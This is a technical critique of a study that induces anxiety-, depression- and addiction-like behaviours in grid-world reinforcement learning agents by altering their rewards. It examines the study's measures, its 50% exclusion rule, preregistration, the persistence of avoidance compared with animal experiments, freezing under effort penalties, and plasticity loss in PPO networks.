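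For visit entropy, count where the agent is after each action. It spends one step in the second cell of the row, five in the third, one in the fourth and three in the fifth. The entropy is

$$-(0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.17$$

The maximum for 25 cells is $\ln 25 \approx 3.22$, so the scaled score is 0.36. The same path scores 1 for wall-hugging, because the whole row lies along a wall, and 0.4 for freezing, because only the run of four turns is long enough to count.

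| Condition at its highest dose | Wall-hugging | Freezing | Repeated triples | Visit entropy | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, in LavaGap | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Anxiety | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Checking | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Depression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| PTSD | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The depression row is the clearest. The agent spends every step turning in one cell, so its freezing score is 1 and its visit entropy is 0. Its wall-hugging score of 1.00 probably only reflects its starting position, since MiniGrid agents often start in a corner.

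Wall-hugging does not distinguish the conditions, since all seven score between 0.93 and 1.00. Mania scores 0.97, impulsivity 1.00 and addiction 0.99. The untreated score comes from LavaGap, but several of the conditions ran in other rooms, and a room's layout can affect the score because every cell in a narrow corridor is next to a wall. A fair comparison needs an untreated agent in each room.

Repeated triples are no better as a sign of compulsion. The PTSD agents score higher on this measure than the checking agents, and so would any agent that walked ten cells in a straight line, which would score 7/8. The stress results are the opposite of what the anxiety label implies. The anxious agents have about half the stress of the untreated ones, presumably because they keep threats out of view.

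Prasad also reports that each condition at a high dose affects its own main measure and leaves the others almost unchanged. Some measures are necessarily zero, because an agent cannot stand on a drug tile in a room that has none. One of Prasad's own experiments also contradicts the claim: in runs that combined two changes, an effort penalty of 0.05 with no anxiety penalty cut the share of risky choices from 50% to 0%. Those agents had stopped moving. Distinguishing them from agents that avoid the lava would require reporting how often each agent reached the safe goal and how often it ran out of time.

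### The 50% rule

Prasad states a rule that could have dealt with such cases, and reports setting it before the analysis. The rule limits the analysis of symptoms to runs that solve the task in at least half of their test episodes, because avoidance can trivially lower success.

The published results are inconsistent with the exclusion rule. The rule should have excluded every agent with a forward share of 0.00, because an agent that never moves forward cannot reach a goal. It should also have excluded agents that die in every episode. The average death rate of 0.70 in LavaGap is impossible under the rule, since no remaining run could have a death rate above 0.50.

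Applying the rule consistently would have created a different problem. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain that researchers should not drop cases by a criterion the treatment can affect, because the remaining treated and untreated cases are no longer comparable. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from leading political science journals, 46.7% had dropped cases or adjusted the results in a way that risks this bias.

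Suppose that without a penalty, seven of ten agents take the risky route and three take the safe one. With the penalty, six of ten agents freeze, three take the risky route and one takes the safe one. The penalty has cut risky choices from 70% to 30%. But if the researcher keeps only the agents that solve the task, three of the remaining four take the risky route, and the penalty seems to have raised risky choices from 70% to 75%.

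It is safer to check an agent's competence before the treatment. Prasad came close to this in another experiment by starting with a trained, untreated agent and then switching on each change. After 150,000 further steps, a quarter of the usual training, all seven patterns had begun to appear. Anxiety, checking, impulsivity and PTSD were close to full strength, while the other three took 300,000 steps. This is better evidence than training from scratch that the patterns can appear in an agent that has already learned the task. The changed reward could still have made a competent agent's policy worse, so the return comparison is still needed.

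### Rooms that hide an effect

The corridor in LavaGap is so narrow that the distance from the lava hardly varies, whatever the agent does. All the agents in the matched-penalty test therefore had similar scores for distance from threats there. This null result is uninformative, and Prasad rightly treats it as a limit of the measure.

The same thing happened when Prasad moved three of the conditions to MiniWorld, a collection of simple 3D environments. The agents saw rooms from a first-person view in 60 × 80 pixel images, and their critics received no appraisals. In the anxiety test, the untreated agents already took the safe route in every episode, so the penalty could not increase avoidance, and all three doses gave the same result. Prasad reports this as a failure to transfer, and it provides no evidence for or against the penalty working in 3D. A pilot run with untreated agents would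 have revealed the problem, and making the risky goal more valuable could have fixed it.

The effort penalty did transfer. Over five seeds, the share of forward moves was 73% without a penalty, 72% with a penalty of 0.01, 5% at 0.03 and zero at 0.1. Reaching the goal earned 1, and the discount factor was 0.99. At a penalty of 0.03, walking to the goal earns less than standing still only if the goal is more than about 29 forward moves away, so whether these agents had learned the best policy depends on that distance.

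The effect of the drug bonus also transferred. The agents spent 63%, 78% and 74% of their time at the drug object at doses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and none without a bonus. Even at a dose of 0.1, an agent that stays there from step 30 until the 250-step limit earns about 6.7, far more than the goal is worth. These agents learned the more rewarding behaviour from pixels alone, so this behaviour does not depend on the grid or the appraisals.

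Prasad calls the two results a double dissociation, meaning that each change affects its own measure and leaves the other alone. The experiment could not test whether the effort penalty affects drug visits, because the room contained a drug object only in the addiction condition. It is also uncertain whether the drug bonus changes the forward share. In Prasad's main text, the share is 76% with the bonus, about the same as without it. In the appendix, which averages three seeds instead of five, it falls from 73% to 47% at the smallest dose and 65% at the largest.

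### A clustering score of 0.31

Prasad also tested whether the patterns form separate groups when nobody labels them in advance. The test used only Approach-Avoidance, where agents had trained under the anxiety, mania, checking and depression conditions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced all the behavioural measures to two dimensions. Prasad then calculated a silhouette score. For an agent whose average distance is $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the nearest other group, the score is

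$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.31. An agent with that score is typically 31% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.26 and 0.50 indicate weak structure. When Prasad included the low doses, the score fell towards zero.

The groups differ, but not sharply. The difference is also little help in ruling out poor learning, since agents that froze because training failed would form a tight group of their own. The test covers only four of the seven conditions, so it cannot confirm Prasad's map of all seven, which uses two hand-picked axes.

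The coordinates on that map do not support Prasad's description of mania as the mirror image of anxiety. Anxiety lies at (0, 1), so its reflection through the origin would be at (0, −1), but mania lies at (1, −0.2), very close to addiction at (1, 0). Some opposition between mania and anxiety would be expected anyway, because Prasad had given them opposite penalties.

Prasad also compared the networks' internal responses to 1,500 views. On a scale where 1 means identical, the checking agents scored 0.56 against the untreated agents, the mania agents 0.75 and the anxiety agents 0.87. Two untreated agents with different seeds would also score below 1, and we need their score as a baseline to judge the others.

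### Were the measures preregistered?

Prasad describes the measures as preregistered. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), this normally means that researchers register their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform before the experiments begin, and later report any departure from the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted as platforms for this. The platforms' time stamps are evidence that the decisions came before the results.

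According to Prasad's reproducibility statement, a configuration file fixes the seeds, the doses and the 50% rule. This makes the runs repeatable, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering a plan in advance, because the file's author can edit it after seeing results. Prasad could still have registered a plan after the trial runs and before the final runs with new seeds.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration makes sense even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. High costs discourage researchers from trying one design after another until something works, so when experiments are cheap, a registered plan has to prevent this instead. This reasoning applies well to small grid worlds that run on ordinary processors.

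*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, has a checkable record of its plans without an outside registry. Its researchers put each plan in their code repository before the relevant data existed, left the plans unedited and published a table of every deviation, including a sign error in one of their predictions. With a similar record for Prasad's study, readers could check when the 50% rule was added to the plan and whether it was ever meant to cover agents that stopped moving.

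## What happens when the added reward is removed

A behaviour that lasts while the altered reward is still in force needs no special explanation. An agent that receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it spends on a drug tile has good reason to stay there. If it stays after this reward is removed, the behaviour that began as an induced trait has become a learning failure.

Prasad removed each of the seven changes and continued the training. Some behaviour patterns disappeared, but avoidance mostly remained. Psychologists had found the same thing in animals long before.

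### Dogs that kept jumping

*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by Solomon and colleagues in which dogs learned to jump over a barrier when they heard a buzzer that signalled a shock. The researchers then switched off the shock device for good and played the buzzer repeatedly, a procedure that normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped.

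The leading explanation of avoidance at the time was Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, which held that an animal learns to fear the warning signal and then finds escaping it rewarding because escape reduces the fear. But if fear drives the jumping, the jumping should stop when the fear does. Reinforcement theory has a similar problem. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains that an animal that avoids every shock gets no further reinforcement for doing so, and should quickly stop.

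Actor-critic models, which *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* links to two-factor theory, offer a way out. The critic learns how bad the warning is, and the actor learns what to do about it. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* simulates rats that press a lever to avoid a shock, and calculates the prediction error as

$$\mathrm{PE} = R + \gamma V - V'$$

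where $R$ is the reward, $V$ the critic's estimate for the present moment and $V'$ its estimate for the moment before. In this model a shock can be worth −4, pressing the lever costs 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the rat has learned that a shock immediately follows the warning, so the critic's estimate for the warning is −4. The rat presses the lever and no shock comes. The prediction error is −0.2 + 0 − (−4) = +3.8, which strongly reinforces pressing. With repetition, the critic's estimate for the warning rises to −0.2, the penalty for pressing. The prediction error is then zero, which neither strengthens nor weakens pressing.

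Once the shock is off, a press still gives a reward of −0.2, as the critic predicts, so the prediction error is still zero. The rat would discover the change only by not pressing. Its reward would then be 0 instead of −0.2, and the prediction error of +0.2 would favour not pressing. A rat that always presses never receives this signal. This also explains how avoidance can outlast fear, since the critic's estimate can recover while the actor's preference stays the same.

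### Why avoidance should eventually fade

*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) models a longer sequence. A light comes on, and the animal passes through six states over time, receiving a shock in the last. At any point before the shock, it can jump over a barrier to safety for a small penalty.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) compares the model with an experiment on rodents. At first the animals could not escape, and a shock came about ten seconds after the light. Then the experimenters opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the rodents still jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping early for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying past the time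 when the shock used to come.

The model accounts for both the persistence and the decline. An animal that jumps in the first state rarely sees the later ones, so their bad values hardly change. But it sometimes jumps a little late and reaches the second or third state, where nothing bad happens. The value of that state improves, so the animal lingers there more often and can learn about the next one. The animal therefore jumps later and later until it stops jumping.

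Avoidance in patients does not seem to fade like this. Moutoussis and Shahar's team conclude that it can slow the correction of a false belief but cannot explain why the belief lasts indefinitely, still less why it grows. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Imagine a person who thinks there is only a 10% chance that coffee shops are safe for them, and that even if they are unsafe, half of all visits pass without trouble. After one uneventful visit, the probability that they are safe should be

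$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

and after another it should be 0.31. Every uneventful visit helps, however sceptical the person was to begin with, provided that they gave safety some chance. The 2018 paper suggests that anxious people may instead treat an uneventful visit as a narrow escape, which would strengthen the fear.

Prasad's agents have no such mechanism. If they occasionally take the risky route by mistake after the penalty is removed, their avoidance should fade too.

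### Pessimism about later choices

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, avoidance, and sequential evaluation*, trace the fault to how an agent evaluates its own future choices. They argue that a standard agent has no reason to avoid places that merely lead to danger, because it can still avoid the danger later. An agent that wrongly believes this later avoidance will fail has reason to stay away from those places.

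Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, give the formula. Q-learning normally values the next state $s'$ by the best action available there. The pessimistic version mixes the best action with the worst:

$$V_\beta(s') = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s',a) + \beta\min_a Q(s',a)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta = 1$ the agent estimates values as if it will always take the worst possible action in the future.

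In a simple example, a path runs through cells A, B and C and ends at a drop. In each cell the agent can walk on or turn back. Turning back ends the walk with a reward of 0, walking off the drop gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. A coin worth 0.2 lies in B. An ordinary agent values both B and C at 0 because it can turn back in either cell. Walking from A to B is therefore worth 0.2, so the agent fetches the coin.

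With $\beta = 0.5$, the value of C is halfway between 0 and −1, or −0.5. Walking on from B is then worth −0.5, so the value of B is −0.25. The walk from A to the coin is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the agent turns back in A. It gives up a reward two steps from any danger, although it could have turned back at any time.

Fetching the coin a hundred times would not correct this agent's behaviour, because each update applies $\beta$ again and B keeps its value of −0.25 for as long as the drop is there. Prasad's agents, by contrast, have no added pessimism in their learning rule, and their penalty came entirely from the reward. Once the penalty is gone, enough successful trips down the lava corridor should teach them that the risky goal is worth more.

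### Removing the seven changes

For the removal experiment, Prasad took agents trained at the highest dose of each change and continued training them for a fixed number of steps, either with the change removed or with it still in place. The agents that kept the change were the control, since extra training alone could alter behaviour. Each condition had five seeds.

| Pattern | Measure | Change removed | Change kept | Untreated |
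|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.53 ± 0.28 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Depression | Share of forward moves | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.35–0.81 |
| Anxiety | Risky goal chosen | 0.20 ± 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.53–0.73 |
| PTSD | Short route taken | 0.20 ± 0.39 | 0.00 | not reported |
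| Impulsivity | Far reward chosen | 0.00 | 0.11 ± 0.22 | about 0.54 |

The ranges for untreated agents cover different rooms or, for anxiety, the two relevant controls. The impulsivity figure is based on the assumption that agents that did not take the near reward took the far one.

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared completely once the added reward was removed. Prasad attributes this to the goal's reward guiding the agent again without distortion. Avoidance became a self-sustaining habit because the safe route still worked, so the agent never encountered evidence against avoidance.

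The prediction errors support much of this account. An agent on the drug tile expects 0.1 at every step, so when the bonus stops and it gets nothing, every step on the tile produces a negative error. An agent that always walks to the safe goal gets the small reward it expects, so it has no error to learn from. By the earlier estimate for the two goals, it gives up about 0.78 per episode, but it never takes the route that would reveal the loss.

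However, the measures may exaggerate the contrast. The three patterns that disappeared were measured by death rate, checking rate and time on the drug tile, which would also be zero for an agent that froze after the change was removed. The other four measures improve only if the agent takes up a different behaviour. Prasad gives no success rates for this experiment, so the table does not show whether the agents that stopped dying or checking went on to reach the goal.

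### One agent in five

The figure of 0.20 ± 0.39 looks like a slight recovery in every agent, but it is almost certainly one full recovery and four failures. If the five agents scored 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.447. The usual 95% interval is then

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.447}{\sqrt 5} \approx 0.39$$

Five agents that each took the risky route in a fifth of their episodes would have an interval near zero.

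One recovery in five is weak evidence that the anxiety pattern persists after the added reward is removed. The Wilson interval runs from 4% to 62%, which includes the 53% of risky choices made by untreated agents with the appraisals. Even if removal fully restored the agents to that level, there would be a 15% chance of seeing at most one recovery. The evidence of persistence is stronger for PTSD, because the untreated agents' average distance from the shock tile suggests that nearly all of them took the short route.

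Removing the change returned the impulsive agents' discount factor to 0.99, which makes the far reward worth nearly twice as much as the near one, yet none of the five agents ever chose it. The control group's mean rate of 0.11 ± 0.22 is consistent with one agent choosing it in about 55% of episodes and four never choosing it. The far reward involves no lava or shock, so an old choice can persist after its cause is removed, even when there is no threat to avoid.

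### A penalty for staying safe

Prasad next tried to get the anxiety and PTSD agents to use the route they avoided again. Adding a reward for reaching it failed because an agent that never goes there cannot collect the reward.

A penalty on the safe route worked. Prasad set it at 0.5 after a short search and gradually reduced it to zero during training. Prasad compares this to exposure with response prevention, a therapy in which patients face a feared situation without the behaviour they normally use to protect themselves. If the two goals are ten steps away, as assumed earlier, the safe one is worth about 0.14, so a single penalty of 0.5 makes it worse than doing nothing. The agent has to look elsewhere, and it can find the risky goal, worth about 0.91, before the safe route becomes attractive again.

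When tested afterwards in the original environment, the anxiety agents chose the risky goal in 93% ± 13 of episodes, and the PTSD agents took the short route in 90% ± 20. These figures are consistent with 14 of 15 anxiety agents and 9 of 10 PTSD agents recovering. Although each comparison group had only five agents, the results are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005 for anxiety and 0.02 for PTSD).

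A penalty is a looser form of response prevention than the one used in animal research. In the 2008 model, the simulated animal could not jump to safety during the exposure phase, so it had to pass through all six states and learn that the shock was gone. This phase only had to make its bad values mild enough that it no longer jumped immediately, and ordinary experience then corrected what remained. This agrees with a finding that Krypotos and colleagues report from exposure therapy, where patients improved about equally whether they ended a session with high or low fear.

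Rodriguez Romaguera (2016) used a similar design with rats that had learned to avoid shocks by stepping onto a platform. For three days the researchers blocked the platform and gave the warning signal without shocks. They then unblocked it to see which rats still used it, because an animal may learn that the signal is harmless and still go back to the platform when it can.

Prasad reports that the recovery lasted after the penalty had faded. But the agents' policies do not change during testing, so they could not have relapsed then. A better check would be to continue training for a long time with no penalty on either route. The agents would probably not relapse, since the risky goal is worth more and they now reach it regularly.

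The procedure may not treat anything specific to anxiety. The recovered agents chose the risky goal more often than either group of untreated agents. A temporary penalty for taking the safe route would probably also move the untreated agents that had settled on it. Giving those agents the same training would show whether Prasad's procedure undoes the effect of the original penalty or helps any agent escape a local optimum.

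### Why the patterns return so quickly

The changes developed much faster than avoidance faded. All seven patterns began to appear in trained, healthy agents within 150,000 steps, so Prasad concludes that the pathological behaviour is "latent in the healthy policy" and that each pattern is only a small change away from it.

Some of this speed has a simpler explanation. A healthy agent can already walk, turn and recognise a goal, which an agent trained from scratch must first learn to do. An agent that regularly uses the lava corridor also receives the new penalty on its next trip. Once it avoids the corridor, it gets no evidence that the penalty has been removed, so the same network can take longer to lose avoidance than to acquire it.

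This also fits addiction, one of the three patterns that needed 300,000 steps, because a healthy agent seldom visits the corner with the drug tile. It does not fit depression, which also needed 300,000 steps even though every forward move is penalised from the start. A useful comparison would be to teach the healthy agent a behaviour with no clinical name, such as always passing through a particular cell. If it learned that in 150,000 steps too, the speed would reflect how easily the network can be retrained and would not show a latent disorder.

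### A habit, or too little randomness?

Prasad's explanation of lasting avoidance depends on the agent not visiting the feared route. A simpler explanation is that the policy had become nearly deterministic, so the agent hardly explored any more. Any agent with so little randomness would keep its old route, even if it had never been penalised for seeing threats.

The training settings make this plausible. Prasad used an entropy weight of 0.03. For a single choice between two routes, the policy that maximises reward plus the entropy bonus takes the worse route with odds of

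$$e^{-\Delta/0.03}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value. If the difference is 0.1, the agent takes the worse route about once in 29 times. If it is 0.3, the penalty for a single step with every threat in view at the highest dose, the agent takes it about once in 22,000. PPO programs often rescale the advantages, so the real odds will differ, but they fall just as steeply. Continued training of 150,000 steps, for instance, would allow about 7,500 episodes of twenty steps. An agent that tried the corridor once in 100 episodes would make 75 attempts, while one that tried it once in 22,000 would probably make none.

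The depression result suggests the same thing. Once the effort penalty is removed, an agent that turns on the spot earns and loses nothing, so the entropy bonus becomes the main influence on its policy. The bonus alone would bring the share of forward actions to 0.33. The narrow interval implies that all five agents ended close to 0.20, as expected if they were slowly becoming more random and had not yet learned to reach the goal. They might have found it with more time.

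The impulsive agents' behaviour also supports the simpler account, since they kept their choice when no threat was visible. A very low learning rate is an unlikely cause. Prasad's settings reduce the rate steadily over a run, but the mania, checking and addiction agents changed completely in the same experiment, so training could evidently still alter a policy.

The two accounts overlap, because an agent with no randomness left will not come across new evidence either. To separate them, one would measure each agent's probability of turning towards the risky route when the penalty is removed, then count how often it reaches the risky goal during further training. The best comparison group is agents that were never penalised but settled on the safe goal by chance. If penalised and unpenalised agents with the same initial probability recover equally often, the penalty's only lasting effect was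 to leave the policy with too little randomness. A lower recovery rate among the penalised agents would mean that the penalty had another lasting effect.

Counting visits would also identify any agent that reaches the risky goal hundreds of times without changing its behaviour. Neither account explains why such an agent did not learn from those visits, so one would then have to test whether its network had lost some of its ability to learn.

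## Agents that freeze or repeat themselves although the reward was not changed

With common PPO settings, Prasad's untreated agent turned in place among moving obstacles, and an observer could hardly have told it apart from the agents labelled depressed.

Prasad chose new settings from a grid of six combinations, raising both the learning rate and the entropy weight. The preprint gives no results for the other new combinations, so it is unclear whether faster learning or more exploration helped the agent.

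The fix was incomplete. Plain PPO still succeeded in only 30% of episodes in this room and died in 1%, so about 69% must have ended at the time limit. Probably about three of the ten seeds learned to reach the goal and the others mostly turned. The average share of forward moves was 0.35, close to the 0.33 of an agent that acts at random, but a random agent would hit a moving obstacle in far more than 1% of episodes. In this room, the effort penalty was acting on agents that seldom reached the goal even without it.

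### Did the effort penalty make standing still worthwhile?

The other three rooms are a better test, because untreated agents solved them in every episode. Prasad doesn't give the path lengths, so the comparison needs some assumptions. Suppose that the agent starts in one corner with the goal in the opposite corner, as is usual in the standard MiniGrid rooms, and that the goal earns 0.95 after the deduction for time. The two goals in Approach-Avoidance are again ten steps away, and the room with moving obstacles is as large as the one from 2024. If the goal is $n$ forward moves away and each move costs $c$, walking there is worth

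$$0.95 \times 0.99^{n-1} - c\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1})$$

This leaves out turns, which would delay the reward by a few steps. Standing still is worth 0.

| Room | Forward moves to the goal (assumed) | Penalty above which standing still is better | Lowest dose at which agents stopped | Return from walking at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-Obstacles | 14 | 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| LavaGap | 8 | 0.115 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
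| LavaCrossing | 12 | 0.075 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Approach-Avoidance | 10 | 0.091 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Agents had almost stopped moving in 13 of the 16 combinations of room and dose. In ten of those 13, walking to the goal would have earned more than standing still, though only slightly more at the highest dose (0.1) in LavaGap. Most of the "depression" in these rooms was therefore a learning failure. At the highest dose in the other three rooms, standing still was the better policy.

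This would change only if the assumptions were badly wrong. At a dose of 0.01, standing still is better only if the goal is more than 66 forward moves away, and LavaCrossing has at most 49 floor cells. The result is less certain with moving obstacles, because a collision carries a penalty of 1. At the same dose, standing still would be better for an agent that expected to collide halfway on more than about 41% of its attempts.

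A small effort penalty may even have helped in Approach-Avoidance. In the experiment that combined two changes, a penalty of 0.02 alone raised the share of agents choosing the risky goal from 50% to 80%, or from five agents to eight. From ten steps away, the poor goal is worth about 0.13, but the penalties for walking there total 0.19, so the trip is worse than doing nothing. The risky goal is still worth 0.68 after the walking penalties are subtracted. With only ten seeds, however, the rise could easily be chance.

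### How a penalty of 0.01 can stop an agent

Unlike an agent that knows the short route, an untrained agent that wanders would do slightly better by standing still, even if it found the goal every time. Suppose it chooses each of the three actions a third of the time and reaches the goal on the hundredth step of a 200-step episode. The goal is then worth 0.20 after discounting and the deduction for time, but at a dose of 0.01, the penalties for forward moves along the way total 0.21.

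PPO scores each action by its advantage over the agent's current behaviour, not over the best route. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch so that their standard deviation is 1. If no agent reaches the goal in a batch, the effort penalty may be the only difference between the actions, and rescaling can then turn even a tiny penalty into a strong training signal against moving forward. Based on the immediate penalty alone, a forward move has a rescaled advantage of −1.41 and a turn has +0.71, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.1.

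The entropy bonus only weakly counteracts this push. Under the same simplification, when the share of forward moves has dropped to 10%, the penalty lowers the score for moving forward by 0.3 per unit of learning rate, and a bonus with a weight of 0.03 raises it by 0.004. Once the share is 1%, the agent makes about two forward moves in 200 steps, too few to reach a goal eight moves away.

Whether the agent keeps walking therefore depends on how often it reaches the goal early in training. If it does so often enough, the reward of nearly 1 outweighs the penalties and walking becomes more probable. Otherwise, the agent stops walking before the reward can reinforce it. This would explain why the freezing thresholds in the table do not follow the break-even penalties. Agents kept walking under a larger penalty in Approach-Avoidance, which has an open path to one of its goals, than in LavaGap,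 although the goals in Approach-Avoidance are probably farther away. Malegaonkar's agents, which stood still under a penalty of 1/128, probably also reached the goal too rarely at the start.

Prasad's method of adding a change to an already trained agent would test why agents freeze in LavaCrossing at a penalty of 0.01. Such an agent has already learned the route to the goal and still earns about 0.74 by taking it. If it keeps taking the route while agents trained from scratch with the penalty freeze, the penalty prevented those agents from discovering the route rather than making it unattractive.

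### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent can also learn a task and later perform it badly. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), following Dohare and colleagues (2024), defines *plasticity loss* as a gradual decline in a network's ability to adapt to new data, objectives or tasks. Reinforcement learning is prone to it because the training data keep changing. As the policy improves, the agent visits different states and the critic has to predict different returns.

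One symptom is a growing number of inactive units. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is negative in every state the agent encounters, the unit always outputs 0 and passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. Those weights then stop changing, so the unit usually stays inactive.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds for each setting. They measured the *feature rank* of the last hidden layer, whose activations the network uses to choose an action. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in those activations. For example, if three directions have strengths 10, 1 and 0.5, the variation they capture is proportional to the squares, 100, 1 and 0.25. The strongest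 direction captures 98.8%, so a second is needed and the rank is 2. A low rank means that the network treats many different situations as nearly the same.

The rank of the policy network fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, which tested each of four robots with two types of unit. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the robots. Reusing each batch for more rounds of training sped up the decline. Moalla and colleagues also copied the network at different stages and trained each copy for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network. The later copies did worse, which means the networks had lost some of their ability to learn anything new.

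PPO's clipping should have prevented sudden damage, but it became ineffective as the rank fell, probably because clipping works on one sample at a time. If the network can no longer tell one state from others, samples from the other states keep changing the first state's action probabilities even after its own sample has reached the clipping limit.

The collapsed agents' policies had high entropy, which normally suggests healthy exploration, but they gave the same nearly even action probabilities in every state. The feature layer was dead, so the policy depended only on the output layer's constant terms and not on what the agent saw. An agent like this would wander or jitter instead of turning steadily in one direction.

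*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tracks the decline over longer training, using 15 seeds on simulated walking tasks for 400 million steps. With the standard optimiser, Adam, the share of dormant units rose steadily, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when returns also fell. The share stayed nearly flat under the paper's own method and under continual backpropagation, an earlier method from Dohare and colleagues. Both methods reset little-used units during training.

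Prasad's agents trained for 600,000 steps in most rooms, less than 1% of the time this decline took. The tasks and networks differ, so this comparison is rough, but slow decay is unlikely to explain why an agent never learned to cross the room.

Counting dormant units, which produce little output, can also mislead. *PRIME* (2026) studied a version of PPO that controls several drones in a simulated emergency network. Nearly 60% of the units were dormant in one layer of the critic, and 31% to 58% in one layer of the policy. But in three of the four hidden layers, training was still changing some dormant units, so resetting them would discard units that were still learning. To avoid this, ReGraMa, a 2025 method described in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, uses the size of each unit's gradient to decide which units to reset.

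### When the actions lose their randomness

Too little randomness can damage learning in another way if actions are continuous, such as the force in a robot's joint. PPO then usually outputs an average action, $\mu$, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is the action taken. A typical action is about $\sigma$ away from the average, so the gradient is typically about $1/\sigma$. Cutting the noise to a tenth makes the gradient ten times as large.

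*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the full PPO objective. It also shows that the objective's sharpness, its strongest curvature, grows as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so reducing the noise to a tenth reduces the largest stable learning rate to a hundredth. The proofs assume that the averages involved stay finite and that the noise changes little between updates.

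This result connects two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately, because the loss of exploration can itself create conditions associated with plasticity loss. Grieco and colleagues also report experiments in which known remedies for plasticity loss worked partly by changing $\sigma$. Their theorems don't apply to Prasad's agents, which choose among three discrete actions and have no $\sigma$.

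### Finding out why an agent is stuck

These explanations lead to different predictions about a spinning agent. The table lists the predictions for clear cases, although a real agent's behaviour may have several causes.

| Check | Spinning is the best policy | Exploration ended too early | The network collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, compared with walking to the goal | Higher | Lower | Lower |
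| Entropy of the policy | Usually low | Low | Can be high |
| Action probabilities in different states | Can differ | Can differ | Nearly identical |
| Ability to fit new targets | Normal | Mostly normal | Poor |
| More exploration with the same network | Spins again | May find the goal | Helps little |
| A new network with the same settings | Spins again | Depends on the seed | Learns at first |

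A healthy-looking average entropy does not rule out a collapsed network. Early loss of randomness lowers entropy, but the collapse that Moalla and colleagues found raises it. Comparing the action probabilities across states shows whether the network has collapsed. For a first check, it would be enough to test the network separately on a goal directly ahead, a wall and an obstacle.

The untreated agent among the moving obstacles fits the middle column best, because it froze within a short training run and using new settings from the start of training helped at least some of the time. Logging its entropy and how often it reached the goal during the first few thousand steps would test this.

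### Weaker connections and fewer optional rewards

In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers and colleagues (2024) deliberately weakened an agent's neural network. Depression is associated with a loss of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on neurons where many synapses form. They imitated this loss with *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks every connection in proportion to its strength.

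Their agent moved around a small room with a required goal that gave a large reward and ended the episode, several optional goals that gave small rewards, and a hazard that gave a punishment. The network had only ten hidden units. Healthy agents, which had no weight decay, collected almost two optional goals per episode, while agents weakened by weight decay tended to collect one. The weakened agents settled on their strategy sooner, but it earned less reward.

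The weakened agents also assigned lower values to every action, gave less weight to distant rewards and began to avoid the hazard from farther away, although the rewards and the discount factor were the same for both groups. Chalmers and colleagues attribute the results to a loss of capacity, since a weakened network may only have room for the simplest useful strategy. In a room containing only the required goal, the weakened agent did slightly better than the healthy one.

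Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Weight decay adds $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ to the squared error for each weight $w$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Imagine a single weight that should learn a value of 1. It minimises

$$(1-w)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda w^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad w = \frac{2}{2+\lambda}$$

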